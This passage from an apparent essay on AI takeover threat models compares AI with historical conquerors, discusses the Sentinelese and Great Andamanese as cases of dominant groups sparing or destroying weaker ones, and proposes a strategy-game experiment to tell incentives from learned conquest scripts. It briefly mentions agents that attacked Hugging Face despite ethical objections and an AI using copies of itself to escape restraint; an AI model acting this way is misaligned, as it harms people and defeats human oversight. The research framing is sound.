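Other historical restraints might also fail to hold back an AI. A human conqueror needs soldiers, who can refuse orders, desert or talk to the press, whereas an AI could use copies of itself that mostly agree with it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face objected on ethical grounds, but this rarely changed what they did. Outside observers could restrain an AI only if they had some power over it, so they would probably have to be other AI systems.

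A dominant group's values could lead it to spare a weaker population even when it has no practical reason to. The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal, have nothing that India needs and could not resist its army. India forbids outsiders to visit them, and it did not retaliate when they killed an American missionary in 2018. India loses little by respecting their wishes, because their island isn't worth much to it. In 1858 the British built a prison colony on the land of the nearby Great Andamanese, whose numbers then fell from several thousand to a few dozen, largely because of disease. India's treatment of the Sentinelese shows that a dominant group can spare people it doesn't need, but one case isn't enough to tell whether dominant groups usually do.

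### History as evidence and as training text

The model above uses history as evidence about incentives. If conquerors killed people because they wanted land and faced little resistance, any agent with similar goals might do the same, including an AI with no human motives. This argument depends on accurate history. If disease caused most of a population's decline, for example, the decline is much weaker evidence of what conquerors chose to do.

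Language models also learn from written history, and might pick up a script in which the stronger party arrives, makes allies, betrays them and takes the land. False stories can influence a model as much as true ones. For example, many books repeat the legend that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god, although most historians now doubt it. People also write more about massacres and feuds than about uneventful trade. But much modern writing condemns conquerors, and a model could learn that judgement along with the script.

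Essays about AI conquest, such as those comparing AI with Cortés, might influence a model's behaviour more than the histories they cite, even if their historical argument is wrong. Unlike a history of Mexico, they describe what an AI might do, and the findings of Tice and colleagues suggest that such documents could have this effect. No known experiment has compared the influence of the essays with that of the histories.

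Researchers could separate the effects of incentives and scripts by having a model govern a weaker population in a strategy game. They would vary whether the population's work was useful, and whether the game used the language of empire or described the same rules as warehouse management. A model that spared only useful people under both descriptions would be responding to incentives. If it became harsher only when the game called it a conqueror, it would more likely be following a script.
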